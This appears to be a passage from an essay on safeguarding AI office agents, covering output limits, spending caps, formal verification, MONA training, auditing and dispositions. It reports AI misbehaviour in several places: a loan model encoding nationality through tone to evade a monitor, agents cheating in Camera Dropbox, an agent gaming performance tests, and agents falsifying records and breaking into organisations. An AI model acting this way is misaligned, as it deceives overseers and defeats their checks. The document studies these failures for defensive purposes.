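Restricting the form of an output limits both how much of a secret can leak through it and how far untrusted text can influence an agent. In one of Garby's examples, an agent reads an email from a stranger and picks a subject line for its reply from a fixed list of $n$ categories. An attacker who controls the email can steer that choice, but the choice carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits and can't introduce new text. FIDES includes the type of each value in its labels, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but refuse free text from it. The FIDES researchers didn't use this feature in their tests, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

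Even a few bits can have a large effect. A single yes-or-no answer could decide whether the clean-up function runs on the live database. A narrow format still helps, because it limits the agent to a list of options short enough for the firm to check in advance. If the agent has to pick one of the firm's two warehouses on a form instead of writing the warehouse email freely, a planted instruction could still send the crates to the wrong warehouse, but not to a thief. If the firm would accept either warehouse, it doesn't need to judge the agent's choice.

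As with any fixed form, the agent can't make special requests, and adding a free-text box for them would remove the limit. The clerk can also remove it by phoning for instructions and following whatever they are.

### Caps on spending and on speed

A spending cap gives the firm a limit in money. Suppose it lets the agent pay the supplier up to \$2,000 per calendar day, and an accountant compares payments with deliveries every Friday at noon and can stop the agent. In the worst case, the agent starts wasting money just after one check and spends the full amount every day until the next. That week includes parts of eight calendar days, because both Fridays count, so the largest loss is

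$$8\times\$2{,}000=\$16{,}000.$$

If the cap applied to every 24-hour period instead, the largest loss would be \$14,000. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent made a mistake or followed a planted instruction, or on what the supplier does with the money. But it assumes that the accountant checks the spending, because with nobody checking, the agent could waste \$730,000 in a year without breaking the cap.

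The monitor also has to count correctly. If the bookkeeping agent can pay from the same account under its own cap, the largest possible loss doubles, so the firm needs one counter for the account. The monitor has to add each payment to the total before releasing the money, or two simultaneous payments could both pass the check. The cap also delays legitimate work, since a \$3,000 invoice needs either a person's approval or two days to be paid.

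A cap limits harm only in the unit it counts. For payments, that unit is close to the harm. For deletions, it measures the harm less closely. The caretaker that allows ten deletions a night limits the loss to 70 records between weekly checks, but one of those records may matter far more than the other 69. A cap on emails barely limits the harm, because a single email can redirect a shipment.

Rate limits slow an agent down, which helps only if somebody uses the extra time to stop it. Silverlock warns that limits designed for people may react too slowly, because an agent can read a table and send it out before such a limit triggers. The limit therefore has to apply before each action takes effect.

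The agent may also be able to put the firm in debt without making a payment. If it emails the supplier to order 500 crates and the clerk ships them, the firm owes for 500 crates, although the payment counter is still at zero. The firm could agree with the supplier that no order above \$2,000 is valid without a manager's signature, but the limit would then depend on the clerk checking for the signature.

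### Why these limits last

Each of these limits tracks a quantity that later steps can move in only one direction. Data never drops to a lower level, the set of permitted readers never grows, further processing never makes a private statistic less private, and money already counted against a cap stays counted. The monitor can therefore check the quantity once, at the boundary, without predicting what comes next. But an action that is harmless at the boundary can become harmful later, as when the clerk applies an email to the wrong order or the data a function uses changes.

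The limits differ in how much they depend on others. Bell and LaPadula's rules and information-flow labels hold only if every later system enforces them, so they don't hold outside the firm. A differentially private count holds whatever its recipients do, and so does a cap on payments if the firm cares only about the money in that account. The more the possible harm depends on what people do next, such as a clerk filling an order or a competitor working out who won a contract, the less any of these limits restricts it.

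## Assurance from outside the monitor

Labels and caps don't determine what the supplier's clerk will do with an email, so any assurance about that has to come from outside the monitor. Researchers have looked for it in mathematical models of the world, training that keeps an agent's plans understandable to its overseer, penalties after the fact, and the agent's character.

### Proof relative to a world model

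*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the proof past the boundary. In this design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the outside world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

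This proposal is a response to the claim that a monitor's guarantee covers only boundary events. If the world model includes the firm's build server and database, the proof also covers the records the server deletes at night.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect comes near the bottom, and causal models that human experts have fully audited come higher. The top level uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The firm's cap on payments comes close to this level.

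Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against each. For the warehouse email, the list would include a clerk who telephones first and a clerk who redirects crates that the old site needs on Monday. The email fails the check for the second clerk, so the verifier can't approve it. If the firm removes that clerk from the list, the email passes, but the proof no longer covers the case that worried the firm. The method makes the uncertainty about human behaviour explicit, but the firm must still choose between blocking a useful email and accepting a risk.

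### Can a model cover people and institutions?

The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, not to the world itself. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this could not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

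The essay's example of a chatbot is closer to the office agent. Someone who wants to prove that a chatbot's reply won't misinform anybody can't know whether the recipient will post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and so can't know whose mind to model. *AI and World Models* (2026), which favours world models, accepts that they must include the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) points out that if the model is wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* complains that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality.

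A commenter on the essay replies that it argues against a stronger proposal than anyone needs, since proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The reply is fair, and the firm can use similarly narrow specifications, but "the clerk won't misapply this email" isn't a narrow specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex, and they give several answers. A model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof about $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least

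$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, that is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000, so an agent that works all year needs a very good model. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This may be right about an AI trying to take control, but it doesn't help with accidents, because the office agent can mislead the clerk without being able to predict what the clerk will do. Finally, they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. I think few of the critics would deny that, but some assumptions are much easier to check than others.

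Even with a correct world model, someone must still decide what to prove. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish the gap between model and world from the gap between written requirements and what people want. In one of their cases, an agent had to speed up a program that stores data. It made the program six times faster by having it regenerate the predictable test data instead of storing it, and the program passed every correctness test. The requirements didn't say that the program had to store what its users gave it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in a changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. They recommend using evidence from deployment to revise the requirements, the model and the tests, while people keep authority over the important judgements.

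### Where the work stands in 2026

Dalrymple launched the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that now guides the programme, that it originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified gatekeeper. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely. General AI models had also improved faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof.

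The applications have narrowed too. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. An earlier project on pharmaceutical supply chains continues, and it is the closest the programme comes to the firm's supplier. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes.

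The change suits the clean-up function because the build server, the order-tracking program and the database are all software, so the firm could in principle model them and prove something about what a commit will delete. An earlier American programme showed that verified software can withstand sustained attack by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter, and AI may make such proofs much easier to produce. But in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. A firewall is a monitor at a boundary, so proving it correct would make mediation more reliable without extending the guarantee to what happens on the other side.

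### Approving only what the overseer can follow

When an overseer trains an agent by scoring its actions, the agent may know something about an action that the overseer doesn't. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the informed oversight problem. For example, if the office agent knows that its clean-up function will delete orders still under warranty, and the reviewer can't tell, the reviewer rewards code that merely looks good.

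One attempted solution, according to *Informed oversight*, is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes as well as its action. The overseer then has all the agent's information, but must understand how the agent thinks to use it. Another is to reward the agent for explaining itself. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, notes that this fails when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action. The overseer could also refuse any proposal it can't understand. Christiano's example is an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody understands. Refusing such proposals is safe, but it means giving up the good ones too.

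Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, accept that loss and build a training method around it. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the total of its present and future rewards, so it can discover long plans that score well for reasons nobody anticipated. Under MONA, the agent maximises only the reward for its next action. To keep it from being short-sighted, the overseer adds a second reward for how useful the action seems likely to be later. If $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, the two objectives at step $i$ are

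$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j\Bigr], \qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ the overseer's approval. All of the agent's foresight now has to come through the overseer. In a formal model of incentives, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent gains nothing by influencing later states or rewards.

The method addresses the claim that a checker often can't determine what an artifact will do. It leaves the checker unchanged and tries to prevent the agent from ever learning to produce artifacts whose value the checker can't assess.

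### The loan experiment

In one experiment, a language model had to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave the nationality out, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. A second model monitored the rewriting and penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100%. The first model could therefore make more correct decisions by breaking the rule and using nationality.

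The agent with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this agent's performance fell sharply, which showed that nationality was driving its decisions. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same income and expenses more doubtfully for an English applicant, whom the data marked for rejection, than for a Welsh one.

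The MONA agent's penalties were just as low, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions. It scored about as well as possible without that information. A rule based on cash flow is right 70% of the time and a rule based on nationality is always right, so ignoring nationality could lower accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The firm running the agent would gladly accept that loss here, but in other tasks the lost performance would be worth having. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it, because no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct.

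The monitor does not fully explain the hidden messages. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still encoded the information without stating it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

In another variation, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the copy towards the right answer, and nationality became a factor again. The firm would run the same risk if it trained its agent to write whatever emails got the best response from the supplier. Approval therefore has to depend on how good a plan looks in advance, which rules out the most obvious evidence about downstream effects, the actual results.

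A real overseer will often be another trained model, and the agent may then complete its task less often. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a simple game in which the agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original results, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training, while agents trained using MONA with an ideal overseer never cheated and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent still never cheated, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so the agent may just have needed more training.

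The main objection to MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues raise themselves, is that it does not prevent harm done in a single step. They answer that bad single steps are usually easier to spot, and that designers should make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. The firm could ask for the clean-up function in small pieces, each with an explanation. But sending the warehouse email is one step, and the overseer could not learn from any smaller step how the clerk will read it.

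### Locks and police

Most security outside computing doesn't depend on predicting anything. In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), Lampson observes that it is easy to break into a house, and that people live with this because burglars get caught often enough to make burglary unattractive. If a crime brings a gain $g$, the chance of punishment is $p$ and the punishment costs the criminal $F$, then a rational criminal holds back when

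$$g<pF.$$

Locks only have to prevent casual intrusion. Perfect defences such as safe deposit boxes exist, but they are so expensive and inconvenient that people use them to protect very few things. Lampson concludes that security depends "more on police than on locks", and that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers matter more than prevention.

He makes an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and there are no police or courts to punish the attackers. The reference monitor came from that setting. An ordinary manufacturer may need the monitor's guarantee less than the Air Force did.

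Accountability is a response to the claim that a policy about later effects often can't be decided from the events so far. An auditor checks the policy afterward, when there are more events to go on. On Friday the auditor can read what the clerk did on Tuesday, but by then the crates have already gone to the wrong place.

### Employees, agents and the firms that run them

The firm's purchasing manager can do nearly everything the office agent can, including telling the supplier to deliver to a new warehouse. Nobody asks for a proof that the manager's emails will have good effects. The manager's employment contract can't cover every situation either, as economists have long said of contracts in general. The firm relies on the manager's wish to keep a job and a reputation, on the law, and on colleagues who would notice something odd. One can reasonably ask why an agent should have to meet a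 higher standard.

Deterrence transfers badly to AI agents, because a threat works only on somebody who expects to be caught and would mind. The firm can switch an agent off, and its developer can retrain it, but these are repairs. They would deter the agent only if it acted to avoid them, and an agent that works to avoid being switched off is a bigger problem than a misdirected shipment. There is nobody to deter if the harm comes from an honest mistake, and if it comes from a planted instruction, the person to deter is whoever wrote it. Lampson concedes in the paper's published abstract that network attackers are hard even to find.

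Auditing transfers much better, and in some ways it works better on agents than on people. The firm can record everything an agent does. It can also rerun the agent with one fact changed, as the researchers did with nationality, which nobody can do with a purchasing manager. But an agent can do far more damage than a manager before Friday's audit. Some of OpenAI's agents also falsified parts of their own records in July 2026, so the firm would have to keep its logs where the agent can't alter them. It would also have to review permissions that nobody has complained about. Lampson notes that people notice at once when they have too little access, while too much goes unnoticed until an audit or an attack. The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database had excess access that had gone unnoticed.

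That leaves the firm, which can be sued and go bankrupt. Lampson (2009) writes in *Usable Security* that organisations and vendors respond to the incentives they perceive. Suppose one in 200 unchecked emails about delivery addresses causes a loss of \$50,000. The expected loss is \$250 per email, so a \$20 check by a manager is well worth it if the firm bears the loss. If the supplier bears it, the firm saves \$20 by skipping the check.

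Liability therefore gives the right person a reason to be careful without anyone having to predict what a particular email will do. It works best for losses that are frequent enough to estimate and small enough to pay. A firm worth \$2 million has little financial reason to prevent a \$2 million loss from becoming a \$20 million one. Responsibility can also be hard to assign when the firm, the model's developer, the author of a planted instruction and a clerk who didn't telephone all contributed. Employers face both problems with their staff, but one employee can rarely affect as many people as an agent that can publish software to strangers' machines.

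### Relying on the agent's own dispositions

Besides relying on fear, firms try to hire people who wouldn't steal even if they could. Using agents that wouldn't misuse their access similarly addresses the concern that an agent can cause more than it is permitted to do directly. What a program can cause depends on how programs behave as well as on their permissions, so a path from the agent to the production secrets does no harm if the agent never uses it.

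Good dispositions also make the other safeguards more effective, because a fallible judge lets fewer violations through when the agent attempts fewer.

For some harms, there may be little to rely on except assurance from outside the monitor. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves guarantees about actions at the boundary, excludes truthfulness and manipulation because they depend on what the AI's output means. It says these harms need methods that work on what the model tends to generate. In the warehouse email, a careful agent would add that crates already on order should still go to the old site. That sentence would prevent the clerk's mistake, though no monitor would have required it.

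A well-meaning agent can still be wrong, or can follow a planted instruction in good faith. It is also hard to find out what an agent's dispositions are. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They say its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles. That is generous, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. The test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million miles. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. People who want to exploit an agent will also adapt to how it behaves.

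Dalrymple and colleagues add that tests can't easily rule out a system that detects tests and behaves differently during them. The loan agent shows that a test can mislead even when the system isn't doing this. A monitor checked every word the agent wrote and found almost nothing wrong. The problem appeared only when the researchers changed the nationality, and they knew which fact to change.

### What the laboratories' reports show

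Anthropic's 2026 reports on its models' break-ins at real organisations are a good test of how well a developer can judge its own models, because the company had full records and every reason to study them. Between July and September, it went from mainly blaming its own operations to calling the models reckless. If a developer's view of its own model can change that much in two months, customers shouldn't put much weight on a general assurance that a model is well behaved.

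Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports either, because the number of opportunities the models had to attack someone is unknown. In most of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, a model may have had no such opportunity, and the company had trouble establishing which runs had internet access.

Dispositions also vary with the situation. In the incident at OpenAI, the agents that looked for ways to cheat were mostly those with impossible tasks. Tests with only solvable tasks might not have revealed this behavior.

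Dispositions still have value, and even people who distrust them end up relying on them. Ammann says that ARIA's programme is designed so that nobody has to trust AI agents blindly, but that how much they help it still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

The firm can at least test its agent more thoroughly than it could test a job applicant. If the agent writes 300 realistic emails and the firm finds nothing wrong with any, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than about 1% of such emails wrong. That still allows up to ten bad emails in a thousand, and the test counts only the mistakes that a reviewer would recognise before the clerk had read the email.
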